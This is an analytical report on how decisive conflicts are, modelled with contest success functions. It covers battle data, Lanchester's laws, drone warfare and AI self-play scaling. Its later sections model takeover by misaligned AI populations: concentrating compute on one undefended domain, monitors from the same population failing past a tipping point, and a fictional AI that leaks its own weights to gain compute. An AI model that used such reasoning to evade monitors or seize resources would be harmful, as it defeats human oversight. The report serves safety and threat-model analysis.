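### Decisiveness chosen by the experimenter

Experiments that vary decisiveness often compare just two settings. *Decisiveness, peace, and inequality in games of conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, 2017) compared a noisy contest, in which relative spending determined each player's chance of winning, with a decisive one that the bigger spender always won. Players with unequal resources met repeatedly, and the paper compared their spending on conflict, the inequality of their final wealth and their chances of lasting peace under the two contests. This is the closest laboratory counterpart to the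 question of how decisiveness affects a poorer side. But the decisive contest is the limit in which m is infinite, so the design can detect an effect of decisiveness but cannot locate the value of m at which it begins. Thresholds such as m = 1 for compounding or m = 3 for the richer side's lead lie between the two settings.

No participant in these experiments could be permanently eliminated. In the experiment by Kimbrough and colleagues, everyone started with 500 francs, and only four of the 30 rounds counted towards payment. Bids were capped at 100 francs a round, so even a player who bid the maximum and lost every time would have kept 100 francs, or four dollars. In Duffy and Kim's groups, a complete collapse of production cost one round's earnings, and everyone began the next round with a full supply of time.

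A player who could be wiped out by a single defeat might behave differently. They might accept a poor settlement, or spend everything they had, since anything they held back would be worthless after a defeat. The choice would depend on whether they could survive surrendering, which players in these experiments always could.

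## How decisive are real battles, and would automated weapons make them more so?

In records of past battles, outnumbering the enemy only modestly raised a side's chance of winning a single engagement. The ratio formula gives an effect of about that size when decisiveness (m) is near 0.5. A war of many such engagements can be far more decisive if luck in each one is independent of luck in the others and they all count toward a single prize. Automated weapons would make engagements faster and more numerous, which pushes m higher. But units that run the same software can fail together. In Ukraine, where both armies used drones by the million in 2025, the front moved very little.

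### Lanchester's two laws

During the First World War, Frederick Lanchester wrote equations for how fast two armies destroy each other. In one case, aimed fire, every soldier can shoot at any enemy and turns to a new target after each hit, so each army loses soldiers at a rate that depends only on how many enemies are shooting and how well. This gives the *square law*, under which an army's strength is its effectiveness per soldier times the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because an extra soldier both adds to the army's fire and draws some of the enemy's fire away from the others.

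MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, works through a battle in which a red army has twice as many soldiers as a green army, but green's soldiers are three times as effective. An army's strength in this model is its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, so red's strength is 1 × 2², or 4, and green's is 3 × 1², or 3. If red has 2,000 soldiers and green has 1,000, red wins with 1,000 left. But green wins if it can fight the red army in two separate halves, because red never has all its soldiers fighting at once. Green destroys the first 1,000 and has 816 soldiers left, then destroys the second 1,000 and has 577 left.

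The *linear law* applies when a larger force can't concentrate its extra soldiers against the enemy. In hand-to-hand combat along a narrow front, each soldier faces one opponent at a time. When artillery fires blindly into an area, a larger force there takes more hits, which cancels the benefit of spreading the fire over more soldiers. Strength is then effectiveness times numbers, so red has 2 and green has 3. Green wins this time, with 333 soldiers left.

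The winner's losses also differ between the two laws. If soldiers on both sides are equally good, an army of 2,000 that destroys an army of 1,000 loses 268 soldiers under the square law and 1,000 under the linear law. The square-law winner keeps 87% of its force and can go straight on to the next battle, so an advantage compounds much faster when both sides can aim and concentrate their fire.

Both laws are deterministic, which is why Hirshleifer treated Lanchester's equations as the limit of infinite m. The linear and square laws therefore differ in how numbers add up to strength, while m measures how reliably the stronger side wins. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, warns that treating the equations as deterministic can mislead, because they approximate a random process. The approximation is good only when the armies are large and unevenly matched.

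### Adding luck to the battle

Kearney and Martin (2019), in *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat*, solve a random version of the model in which units fall one at a time. The chance that a given side suffers the next loss equals the other side's share of the current combined firepower. Under the square law, with equally good soldiers, a force of 12 beats a force of 10 about 77% of the time. In Lanchester's original equations, the force of 12 always wins. The ratio formula gives 77% when m is about 6.6.

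Larger forces make the result more certain. The next table applies Kearney and Martin's approximation to a side that has 10% more soldiers than its opponent.

| Forces | Larger side wins, square law | Larger side wins, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 11 against 10 | 65% | 59% |
| 110 against 100 | 88% | 75% |
| 1,100 against 1,000 | 99.99% | 98.5% |

When both forces grow a hundredfold, the larger side's surplus of soldiers also grows a hundredfold, but the effect of luck grows only tenfold, because good and bad luck in separate duels mostly cancel out. For nearly equal forces with N soldiers on each side, the same approximation gives an m of about 2√(3N/π) under the square law and 2√(N/π) under the linear law. With 100 soldiers a side, m is about 20 under the square law and 11 under the linear law.

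The decisiveness of these battles therefore changes with the size of the armies, even when the weapons stay the same. Neither the ratio formula nor the difference formula fits them at every size with a fixed parameter. Hwang built a family of formulas with a parameter that runs from 0, the difference formula, to 1, the ratio formula. When the forces are nearly equal, both random Lanchester battles behave like the formula at 0.5, in which success depends on the difference between the square roots of the two forces.

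A close fight to the finish can also destroy most of the winner's army. Kearney and Martin find that the expected number of survivors grows as the three-quarter power of the forces' size. Two equal armies of 100 would leave the winner with about 33 soldiers, and two of 10,000 would leave it with about 1,050, or a tenth of its army. Real armies rarely fight to the finish. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) mentions a common belief among military experts that a force generally has to retreat after losing more than half its strength.

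### Many engagements, one war

The same averaging works between engagements as within them. Suppose a war consists of n engagements, each side spreads its effort evenly over them, and whoever wins the majority wins the war. If a side's effort exceeds its rival's by a small fraction a, its chance in one engagement of decisiveness m₀ is about 1/2 + m₀a/4. A small gain in that chance raises the chance of winning the majority by √(2n/π) times as much. The war as a whole then behaves, near equal forces, like a single contest with

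m = m₀ · √(2n/π)

At m₀ = 0.5 and n = 101, m is about 4. A side that puts in 20% more effort than its rival wins a single engagement 52.3% of the time, but wins most of 101 engagements 68% of the time and most of 1,001 engagements 92% of the time.

A small number of engagements can cross the thresholds in the theory. With m₀ = 0.5, seven engagements bring m above 1, where the stronger of two rivals prefers a winner-take-all fight to sharing. Fifty-seven bring it to 3, the lowest value at which a richer side can pull ahead in the common-pool model.

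All of this depends on the majority rule. If each engagement settles only its own spoils, such as one village or one shipment, the stronger side's expected share of the total equals its chance of winning one engagement, and m stays at m₀ for any n. More engagements then help the weaker side survive. If a single engagement at m₀ = 0.5 settles the whole prize, a side with half its rival's effort loses everything 59% of the time. With ten separate prizes, it loses all of them in about one war in 200 and usually wins around four.

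A war can also be less decisive than its battles. Häfner's *Clausewitz on Auctions* (2012) models a war between two teams as a tug-of-war, in which each battle is an auction that the higher bidder always wins. Each combatant's stake in a battle is private information, so nobody can be sure beforehand who will bid more. The model gives a reason to apply the ratio formula, with its finite m, to the war as a whole.

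### Failures that all units share

Averaging over many engagements cancels only the luck that differs from one to the next. Bad weather, a broken code, a poor commander or a mistaken doctrine affects many engagements at once, so adding more engagements does not cancel its effect.

If every unit in the stronger army depends on the same control software, and the enemy has a 10% chance of finding a flaw and disabling them all, the stronger side's chance of winning cannot exceed 90%, however many engagements the war has. The ratio formula gives a 90% chance at m = 3.2 when the stronger side exerts twice its opponent's effort, and at m = 1.6 when it exerts four times as much. The formula for many engagements would have put m far above either value.

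Shared failures do not systematically protect the weaker side, because it can suffer them too. If its units all run one program, a single flaw could eliminate it in an otherwise indecisive war. Shared failures still leave the stronger side at some risk, though a side that can field several independent designs can reduce that risk. This matters particularly for AI systems, because thousands of copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

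### What the records show

Historians and operations researchers have tested Lanchester's laws mostly on daily counts of losses. In a general version of the laws, an army's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by a power of its numbers. The exponent is 2 in the square law and 1 in the linear law. MacKay reports that Dean Hartley's analysis of a range of battles implies an exponent of 0.7, so doubling an army would raise its strength by only 62%. But other battles and other ways of counting produce very different exponents, and MacKay concludes that such models are of little use for predicting a particular battle.

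The two most detailed data sets come from the German offensive in the Ardennes in 1944–45 and the tank battle of Kursk in 1943. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (Fricker, 1998) concluded that neither the linear nor the square law fits the Ardennes. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) found that many versions of the Lanchester equations fit both battles about equally well, and none fits very well. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes such mismatches to the randomness of combat.

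The circumstances of the fighting explain losses better than the size of the armies does. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) describes an earlier study that divided the Battle of Kursk into phases according to who was attacking and how well prepared the defence was. With separate estimates for each phase, all three standard laws explained about 80% of the variation in losses. So did a much simpler model that assigned each phase its average losses and ignored the size of the armies.

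In their own analysis of Kursk, Pincombe and colleagues found that each side's losses tracked its own troop numbers rather than the enemy's. This may be because commanders send more troops where they expect harder fighting, although Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole pattern. Soviet losses correlated closely (0.89) with German small-arms fire multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers. For most of the battle, however, the amount of ammunition the Germans fired was unrelated to the number of German soldiers, contrary to Lanchester's assumption that more soldiers mean more shooting.

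Loss counts show how armies wear each other down, but estimating m also requires data on who won. The theory of contest formulas is well developed, and *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) sorts their theoretical derivations into four types, but Jia and Skaperdas found few empirical studies. Most of these studies use a database of battles since 1600 begun by the American military historian Trevor Dupuy. Hwang used its battles to estimate several formulas, and according to Jia and Skaperdas, the ratio formula fits the wars of seventeenth-century Europe.

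Jia and Skaperdas also reproduce estimates by Rotte and Schmidt (2002) of what made attackers win. The average attacker in those data outnumbered the defender by 2.16 to 1. Raising that ratio by one, to 3.16, added about 5 percentage points to the attacker's chance of winning, with other factors held constant. Better leadership added 45 points, higher morale 27, better intelligence 26 and surprise 14, while better technology had no detectable effect. In the ratio formula, a gain of 5 points corresponds to an m of roughly 0.5 if the attacker's initial chance was between 30% and 70%. This is a rough, independent calculation, but it puts m for troop numbers far below the 10 or more that the random Lanchester battles give for a few hundred soldiers.

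Part of the gap is probably an artefact of the data. Attackers gather large forces when they face strong positions, which makes numbers look less useful than they are. The historians who scored leadership and morale also knew who had won, and may have given the winners higher scores for that reason. Jia and Skaperdas discuss these problems and add that armies adjust their effort during a battle depending on how it is going.

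The rest of the gap suggests that luck and skill in real battles are mostly shared across an army. Leadership, morale and surprise affect all its soldiers at once, so having more soldiers does not average them out. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Military Power* (2004), which Hwang summarises, that how armies use their forces is a key factor in modern wars and can make superior numbers almost irrelevant.

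Some evidence points towards higher decisiveness. Hirshleifer cites Dupuy's curves for Allied and German forces in the Second World War, in which success rises most steeply when the two sides are close to equal strength. The ratio formula has this shape only when m is high. At m = 10, for example, the curve is steepest at 45% success. Outcomes may therefore depend strongly on true fighting strength even though they depend weakly on the number of soldiers. It is also impossible to tell from the records whether modern weapons have raised m. Jia and Skaperdas knew of no study that uses data to identify breaks in the technology of conflict.

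### Mass, aimed fire and dispersal

Automation could make real battles fit the model more closely. An army that replaced 100 crewed vehicles with 10,000 small drones would have a hundred times as many units, which multiplies m by ten if their fates are independent. Machines also have no morale to lose, and if each one fires whenever it has a target, the link between numbers and firepower that was missing at Kursk would return. Drones that watch constantly without tiring also bring a battlefield closer to the idealised conditions under which Hirshleifer expected the ratio formula to hold.

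Cheap sensors also turn blind fire into aimed fire, and networked drones can converge on one target from many directions. Both changes push combat toward the square law, which favours the larger force. MacKay describes how the smaller side can respond by spreading out and hiding, so that the enemy has to search or fire blindly. Unaimed fire becomes less effective in proportion to the area its targets spread over. However, scattered units are slow to regroup if the enemy learns to see them.

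The war in Ukraine shows both tendencies. For 2025, Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small first-person-view drones, which pilots steer through an onboard camera. These drones made it dangerous to mass vehicles or troops within many kilometres of the front, so both armies spread out, and infantry often advanced in groups of two or three. Russia gained less than 1% of Ukraine's territory that year, according to mapping by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation.

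If millions of independent drone attacks had been fought over a single prize, the side with even a small advantage should have won quickly. It did not, partly because most of these attacks decided only who held a trench or a tree line, and partly because drones endanger whoever moves in the open, usually the attacker. This defender's advantage is separate from the decisiveness parameter m, so a static front is weak evidence that drone warfare is indecisive. An attacker who overcame that advantage might still advance very fast.

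Jamming causes a shared failure in the sense described above, because one transmitter can cut the radio links of every drone nearby. Both armies responded with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio. Drones that choose their own targets would not need a radio link either, but they would share any weaknesses in their software.

The main defence against long-range attack drones is to shoot them down, and by 2025 Ukrainian firms were making interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars each, against tens of thousands for the drones they destroy. On 7 September 2025, Ukraine's air force reported that Russia had launched 810 attack drones and decoys and that 747 of them had been stopped, leaving 63. The effect of a larger attack would have depended on the limits of the defence. If defenders always stop the same proportion, 20% more attackers means 20% more get through. If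 they can stop at most 747, the same increase raises the number that get through from 63 to 225. Once a defence is saturated, a modest lead in production therefore brings a disproportionate gain, and cheap interceptors matter mainly because they let defenders stop more drones before reaching that limit.

### Speed, production and first strikes

In a long war, armies replace their losses as they fight. *On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare* (Vandenbroucke, 2023) adds a steady flow of new weapons to Lanchester's square-law equations and applies them to the whole Pacific War between Japan and the United States. With few parameters, the model reproduces the overall pattern of ship losses on both sides well.

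In Vandenbroucke's model, when both sides' weapons are equally lethal, the side with the larger K + X/θ wins, where K is its initial stock of weapons, X is its monthly production, and θ is the number of enemy weapons each weapon destroys per month. Suppose red starts with 100 weapons and makes 5 a month, while blue starts with 60 and makes 10. At θ = 0.1, red's total is 150 and blue's is 160, so blue wins because of its higher production. If automation makes weapons five times as lethal, θ is 0.5 and the totals are 110 and 80. Red now wins because the fighting ends before blue's production can make up for its smaller initial stock. More lethal weapons thus favour the side with more weapons at the start over the side with more industry.

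Vandenbroucke assumes that neither side attacks the other's factories. If red could halve blue's production at the start of the slower war, blue's total would fall from 160 to 110 and red would win. The incentive to strike first is strongest when a rival's strength is concentrated in a few large sites that it can't quickly rebuild.

Two operations in June 2025 show how small drones can help with such a strike. Ukraine's security service smuggled drones deep into Russia on lorries and attacked several bomber bases on the same day. Ukraine claimed hits on 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about half that number. Later that month, Israel opened a 12-day air campaign against Iran partly with drones that its agents had hidden inside the country, and within days it claimed control of the air over Tehran. Neither operation eliminated the targeted state. Russia kept bombing Ukrainian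 cities, and Iran's government survived.

Data centres are similar targets, since they are large, expensive and dependent on outside power. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state which feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage through AI would sabotage the rival's projects, starting covertly and going as far as strikes on data centres. They expect this threat to deter any state from racing for dominance. This works only if rivals can see an advantage coming and the crucial computers are within their reach. A project that was well hidden or spread over many sites would escape the threat.

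### Nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons change the value of victory without changing the odds of winning a battle. Suppose a prize is worth 100 and the stronger side has a 99% chance of winning it. If a defeated opponent would retaliate one time in five and destroy something worth 1,000 to the winner, the expected loss of 198 is twice the expected gain of 99. Raising the chance of victory to 100% would barely change this comparison. The attack is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below one in ten.

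To make retaliation unlikely, the attacker has to find and destroy nearly every launcher, so having many launchers helps the weaker side. If there are 20 launchers and each attack succeeds 95% of the time, at least one launcher survives 64% of the time. At a 99% success rate, the chance is still 18%, and the attacker needs about 99.5% to get it below one in ten. These figures assume that the attacks succeed or fail independently. A new sensor that could track every submarine, or a flaw in the command network that disabled every launcher, would remove the protection all at once. Retaliation also deters an AI system only if it can destroy something the system needs, such as the data centres it runs on.

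## How does a larger share of compute become a larger chance of winning?

When AI systems learned two-player games by playing against themselves, their odds of winning rose as a power of the ratio of their compute, as in the ratio formula. Experiments from 2021 and 2022 put decisiveness (m) between about 0.55 and 1.3. If misaligned systems held 20% of the compute and aligned systems the rest, these values would give the misaligned side a 14% to 32% chance of winning. Nobody seems to have measured m for an actual conflict between AI systems, where it could be much higher or lower.

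### How a rating contains a value of m

Researchers often rate game-playing programs with the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. The predicted odds depend only on the difference between two ratings. A lead of d points means odds of 10^(d/400) to one, so a 400-point lead means ten to one and an 800-point lead means a hundred to one. A draw counts as half a win.

Suppose a program gains k points whenever its compute grows tenfold. With ten times its opponent's compute, its odds are 10^(k/400), and with a hundred times they are the square of that. For any amounts of compute C₁ and C₂,

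p₁ / p₂ = (C₁ / C₂)^(k/400)

This is the ratio formula, with compute in place of fighting effort and m equal to k/400. A program that gains 400 rating points per tenfold increase in compute has an m of 1, and one that gains 200 has an m of 0.5. Neumann and Gros (2022) derived this relation in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* and used it to reinterpret earlier results. If one measures strength in rating points instead of compute, the contest follows Hirshleifer's difference formula, because logarithms turn ratios into differences.

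### What the board games showed

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. AlphaZero learns a game entirely from self-play and uses a neural network to guide its search through possible moves. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots from different stages of training and had them play about 700 million matches against one another. The best rating achieved at each level of training compute rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, which makes m about 1.25. At that value, a program with twice its opponent's compute wins 70% of the time. Jones rounded this to two thirds, which would be an m of 1.

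Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero on two board games, Connect Four and Pentago. They repeated each training run six times and rated 1,326 agents for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago. For training compute, m was 0.55 in both games. When they trained networks of different sizes for long enough that compute was no longer a constraint, m for network size was 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. From another team's results on simulated football players, they estimated an m of roughly 0.5 for the amount of training data.

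| Game | What the stronger side has more of | m | Chance of winning with twice as much | Chance with four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Training compute | 1.25 | 70% | 85% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | Training compute | 0.55 | 59% | 68% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | Network size | about 0.88 | 65% | 77% |
| Simulated football | Training data | about 0.5 | 59% | 67% |

Neumann and Gros could not explain why the value for Hex was more than twice theirs. They suggested that the games might differ, or that the cause might be that Jones made his networks both deeper and wider, while they only widened theirs. They also left most of the algorithm's settings untuned and warned that tuning could change the exponents. The gap matters because the measured values fall on both sides of m = 1, where an advantage starts to compound in the simplest repeated model. All of them are well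 below 3, the lowest value at which a richer side can pull ahead in a single common-pool contest. However, each value describes a single game. A conflict made up of many such games with one prize at the end would be more decisive, just as a war can be more decisive than its battles.

The formula also holds only over a middle range of compute. In Hex, a program needed a minimum amount of compute before it improved on random play, and this minimum quadrupled with each step up in board size. At the other end, more compute stops helping once a program plays perfectly, so a side with less compute that reaches this ceiling draws level with any side that has more. On the 9×9 board, Jones's programs came very close to perfect play in under three hours on a single graphics processor. Real conflicts probably have a much higher ceiling, if they have one.

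More compute does not always help, even below the ceiling. Larger networks sometimes fail to improve, and *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) links these failures to games where endgame positions are among the most common. Its evidence is that larger networks focused more on these less important positions and handled the early game less well. Elo ratings also assume that strength is *transitive*, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. As Jones points out, this fails completely in rock-paper-scissors. A conflict in which a tactic that takes few resources can counter one that takes many would have no single value of m.

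### Training, thinking longer and running more copies

A side can use compute to train a better system, let each copy think for longer, or run more copies. There is no reason to expect the same exponent for all three.

A side trains a model once, and every copy benefits. But a rival that steals the trained model gets the same benefit without doing the training. If both sides run the same model, the ratio of training compute behind their models is one to one, and training gives neither an advantage at any value of m. This could easily happen between aligned and misaligned systems that descend from the same model. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario, includes a misaligned system that lets Chinese hackers steal its *weights*, the numbers that training produces. It later leaks them to the public so that other governments will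 run it, which gives it access to more running compute without further training.

In Jones's results on the 9×9 board, a program with ten times more training compute could perform just as well with about a fifteenth of the compute during play. This suggests that the exponent m for running compute is roughly 0.85 times the exponent for training compute, so if m is 1.25 for training, it is about 1.1 for running. The true figures are probably somewhat lower, because the programs with more training often had larger networks, which also use more compute on every move.

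Neumann and Gros gave Connect Four agents of different sizes equal compute during play, so larger networks could search fewer moves. Larger networks still did better up to a point, but the exponent was much smaller than 0.88. Some of the benefit of size had come from the extra compute that larger networks normally use during play. In a conflict where speed matters, a side might therefore do better with a smaller model that has time to search further.

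The number of copies may matter most in a conflict between AI populations, but none of these experiments measured its exponent. Jones describes a toy model that he credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Each side draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the side with the highest number wins. Every draw is equally likely to be the highest, so a side's chance of winning equals its share of the draws, and the exponent m is exactly 1. The exponent for copies is also 1 if each copy is an independent attempt to find the best plan.

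Copies of one model are unlikely to be independent, however. If the number of different plans grew only as the square root of the number of copies, m would be 0.5, and if every copy had the same plan, extra copies would add nothing and m would be 0. But copies that fight side by side and can concentrate their attacks would resemble the soldiers in Lanchester's square law, for which m can be far above 1.

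If these advantages multiply one another, their exponents add. Suppose m is 0.6 for training compute and 0.5 for running compute. A side with four times as much of each then has odds of winning of 4^0.6 × 4^0.5, or 4^1.1. The combined exponent could therefore exceed the threshold of 1 even if neither exponent does alone.

### An 80:20 split

Little or no published work seems to apply a contest success function to a conflict between aligned and misaligned AI populations. The calculations in the rest of this section are therefore this report's own, except where they describe a named source.

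Suppose one side has 80 units of compute, the other has 20, and both spend everything on fighting. The larger side's odds of winning are 4^m to one. The table gives the smaller side's chance of winning for this split and two others.

| Decisiveness (m) | Smaller side holds 40% | Smaller side holds 20% | Smaller side holds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 33% | 19% |
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 31% | 5.9% | 0.3% |
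| 4 | 16% | 0.4% | less than 0.001% |

High decisiveness protects the aligned systems if they hold 80% of the compute. At m = 4, a misaligned minority with the other 20% wins about once in 250 conflicts. An aligned minority with 20% would have the same chance at m = 4, but would win one conflict in three at m = 0.5.

One drawback of low decisiveness for an aligned majority is that a small misaligned population can survive and keep taking resources. At m = 0.5, the contest model assigns 19% to a population with 5% of the compute. If this 19% is a share of the prize, the majority faces a continuing loss that it might be able to live with. If it is a chance of winning everything, the majority faces a 19% risk of losing control for good and would have good reason to prefer a more decisive conflict.

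Suppose there is a 70% chance that aligned systems will hold 80% of the compute and a 30% chance that they will hold only 20%. Their chance of winning is then 57% at m = 0.5, 62% at m = 1, 68% at m = 2 and 70% at m = 4. If the two probabilities are swapped, their chance of winning falls from 43% at m = 0.5 to 30% at m = 4. As m rises, the chance that aligned systems win approaches the chance that they hold the majority of the compute. More decisive conflict helps them only if they are more likely than not to be the larger side.

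Assuming that both sides spend everything on fighting favours the majority. Aligned systems are supposed to do useful work, and in the common-pool model the richer side holds back much of its resources for production. The smaller side then takes 30% of the total at m = 2, compared with 5.9% if both sides spent everything on fighting. At m = 4 it takes 15%, compared with 0.4%. An aligned majority is therefore much less secure than its share of compute suggests, unless it can and will move that compute into defence quickly.

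### Strategy-stealing as a claim about decisiveness

Alignment researchers have discussed a similar question without using contest models. The term *strategy-stealing* comes from game theory, where John Nash used an argument of this kind to show that the first player in Hex can always win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too, but both players can't win. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) applied the idea to AI. He assumed that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning influence they can later use for whatever they turn out to want.

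Under this assumption, each side's expected influence is proportional to its resources. If unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%, the humans can divide into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans as a whole should expect 99% of it. Jessica Taylor had proved a version of this in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, for games in which players compete for shares that add up to one and the rules treat every player alike. If a coalition contains four fifths of the players, it can split into four groups that each independently copy the strategy of the remaining fifth. All five groups then expect the same share, so the coalition expects four fifths.

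In the ratio formula, a result proportional to resources means that m is 1. Taylor's argument works for the same reason as the toy model of random draws, in which four times the compute gives four times as many equally good attempts. Symmetry guarantees the majority roughly this result or better, but it sets no upper limit on m and does not guarantee a minority any share. For example, Taylor constructed a game with symmetrical rules in which any majority can take almost everything by having all its members choose the same random action. Outsiders share in the prize only if they guess that action, so the game resembles a contest with a very high m.

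Even this minimum doesn't always hold. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games a coalition of just under two thirds can't get more than half. The 0.55 measured in Connect Four is also below 1, probably because each side has only one seat in a game, so a program with four times the compute can become one better player but not four players that are each as good as its opponent. Strategy-stealing would fail for a majority in any conflict that is decided by a single contest of this kind.

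Most objections to the assumption concern how much a side achieves with each unit of compute, which is separate from m. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI alignment, argued in reply to Christiano that humans make mistakes an ideal strategist would avoid, and that an AI that defers to its users' wishes would repeat them. He added that users might not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano answered that users don't have to choose the strategy themselves, because they can ask the AI to acquire resources and keep them under the users' control. But he shared some of Dai's concern, and worried that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

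How much such handicaps matter depends on the decisiveness m. Suppose the aligned side has 80% of the compute, but each unit of the misaligned side's compute achieves twice as much as a unit of the aligned side's. The contest then works like an 80:40 split, and the misaligned side's chance of winning is 33% at m = 1, 20% at m = 2 and 5.9% at m = 4, so higher decisiveness still favors the aligned side. If each misaligned unit achieves five times as much, the contest works like an 80:100 split. The aligned side is then weaker despite having more compute, and higher decisiveness works against it. The misaligned side's chance is 56% at m = 1, 61% at m = 2 and 71% at m = 4.

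Christiano suggested that an unaligned AI that cares more about the long term would gain only a one-time advantage, which would not change the basic dynamics. In the simplest repeated model, this is right when m is 1 or less, because the gap closes or stays constant. Above 1, a one-time advantage can be permanent. If aligned systems hold 52 of 100 units of compute and lose a tenth of them once, they have 46.8 units against the unaligned systems' 48. At m = 2, they then fall further behind in every round.

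### When a minority can choose where to fight

The split of compute is also a poor predictor of who wins if the misaligned side can win in any of several ways. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* describes a "single domain theorem", which holds that if success in any one domain, such as biological weapons, is enough to take over, defenders have to hold all of them. Aligned systems also have to obey the law, while misaligned ones can steal money and spread to any computer they can break into. Defenders have advantages too, including legal access to money and people and the cooperation of the authorities. The post describes its estimates of the balance in each domain as speculative.

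Suppose there are five such domains with independent outcomes, the 80:20 split holds, and both sides spread their compute evenly. The odds against the misaligned side are then 4^m to one in each domain. Its probability of winning at least one domain is 67% at m = 1, 26% at m = 2 and 1.9% at m = 4.

The misaligned side does better if it can secretly concentrate all its compute on one domain. The aligned side doesn't know which domain to defend, so it puts 16 units into each, while the misaligned side puts 20 into its target. The misaligned side's chance of winning is then 56% at m = 1, 61% at m = 2 and 71% at m = 4. Here a more decisive conflict favours the misaligned side, even though the aligned side has four times as much compute.

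Defences that protect every domain at once restore much of the majority's advantage. If the aligned side puts 40 units into monitoring that helps everywhere and divides another 40 equally among the five domains, an attacker with 20 units faces 48 in any domain it attacks. The attacker's chance of winning falls to 15% at m = 2 and 2.9% at m = 4.

A weaker side may also gain more by threatening to fight than by fighting. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, two misaligned systems estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over, yet they obtain three quarters of all the resources in space. The aligned system accepts this because a war would kill many people and because, like the humans it represents, it prefers a guaranteed quarter to the risk of losing everything. The scenario is invented, so it is not evidence of what would happen, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, commented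 that the United States might instead have refused to negotiate and won everything. But it illustrates how a side that suffers more from conflict may concede more than its chance of winning would justify, which the ratio formula leaves out.

### What alignment costs in the long run

An aligned system that spends part of its resources on humans has less left for competing. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) comes closest to modeling this, though it uses bargaining and natural selection instead of a contest success function. In the model, variants of AI grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave a share to humans, while misaligned ones leave nothing but lose part of their resources if monitors detect them. Misaligned variants spread if their expected loss is smaller than the share that aligned variants give away. For example,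 if aligned variants leave 10% to humans and monitors catch half of the misaligned ones, the monitors have to remove at least 20% of the resources of each one they catch to keep misaligned variants from spreading.

If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread, which creates a tipping point. Suppose monitors would catch half of the misaligned variants if almost every system were aligned. If the monitors remove 40% of what a detected variant holds, misaligned variants die out as long as they make up less than half of the population. If the monitors remove only 25%, misaligned variants die out only if they make up less than 20%.

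Without monitors, Mohseni's growth rule behaves like the repeated contest at m = 1. If aligned systems give up 10% of their compute in every round, the ratio of aligned to misaligned compute falls by 10% each round, and a four-to-one lead is gone after 14 rounds. Other values of m give different results. The table uses the simplest repeated model, in which the two sides fight over all the compute in every round with equal intensity, apart from the part that aligned systems give up.

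| Decisiveness (m) | Aligned systems give up 10% | Aligned systems give up 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | They settle at 47% of the compute | They settle at 41% |
| 0.9 | They settle at 28% | They settle at 4% |
| 1 | They dwindle from any starting share | They dwindle from any starting share |
| 1.25 | They win if they start above 63% | They win if they start above 86% |
| 2 | They win if they start above 55% | They win if they start above 67% |
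| 4 | They win if they start above 54% | They win if they start above 62% |

The disadvantage from alignment matters most when m is close to 1, because a lead then has little tendency to shrink or grow on its own, and a small disadvantage in every round decides the outcome. At low m, a side that falls behind recovers most of what it loses, while at high m the side with the initial majority wins before the disadvantage adds up. The game experiments gave values of m around 1, so this unfavourable range can't be ruled out for AI conflict.

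Humans could offset the cost of serving them by giving aligned systems more help than self-directed ones. Lo and Zhao derive the condition rB ≥ c, where c is the cost of serving humans and B is the benefit of human help. The factor r is zero if both kinds of system receive equal help, and one if only aligned systems receive any. When the condition holds, aligned systems leave at least as many copies as self-directed ones in ordinary times, and more in a crisis. If B is twice c, r must be at least one half, which means that an aligned system must receive at least three times as much help as a self-directed one. Humans can do this only if they can tell the two kinds apart.

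## What could make cyber conflict between AI systems decisive?

Cyber conflict between AI systems could be very decisive, because a small lead in speed or in knowledge of software flaws can turn into control of many machines at once. This is most likely when captured machines join the attack, or when both sides run the same software. An attacker needs to find only one gap, but this mainly helps whoever attacks, not necessarily the larger side. Patching, variety among systems and hidden copies make complete elimination harder. AI agents can already carry out long attacks on simulated networks, but the main tests use undefended networks, so they can't be used to estimate m. Calculations below that cite no source are independent and based on simple assumptions.

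### One flaw everywhere, or one gap among many

Suppose one side runs its AI systems on ten equal groups of machines, and its rival has a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in any given piece of software. If all ten groups run the same software, the side has a 10% chance of losing all its machines. If each group runs different software, it still loses a tenth of its machines on average, but its chance of losing them all is one in ten billion.

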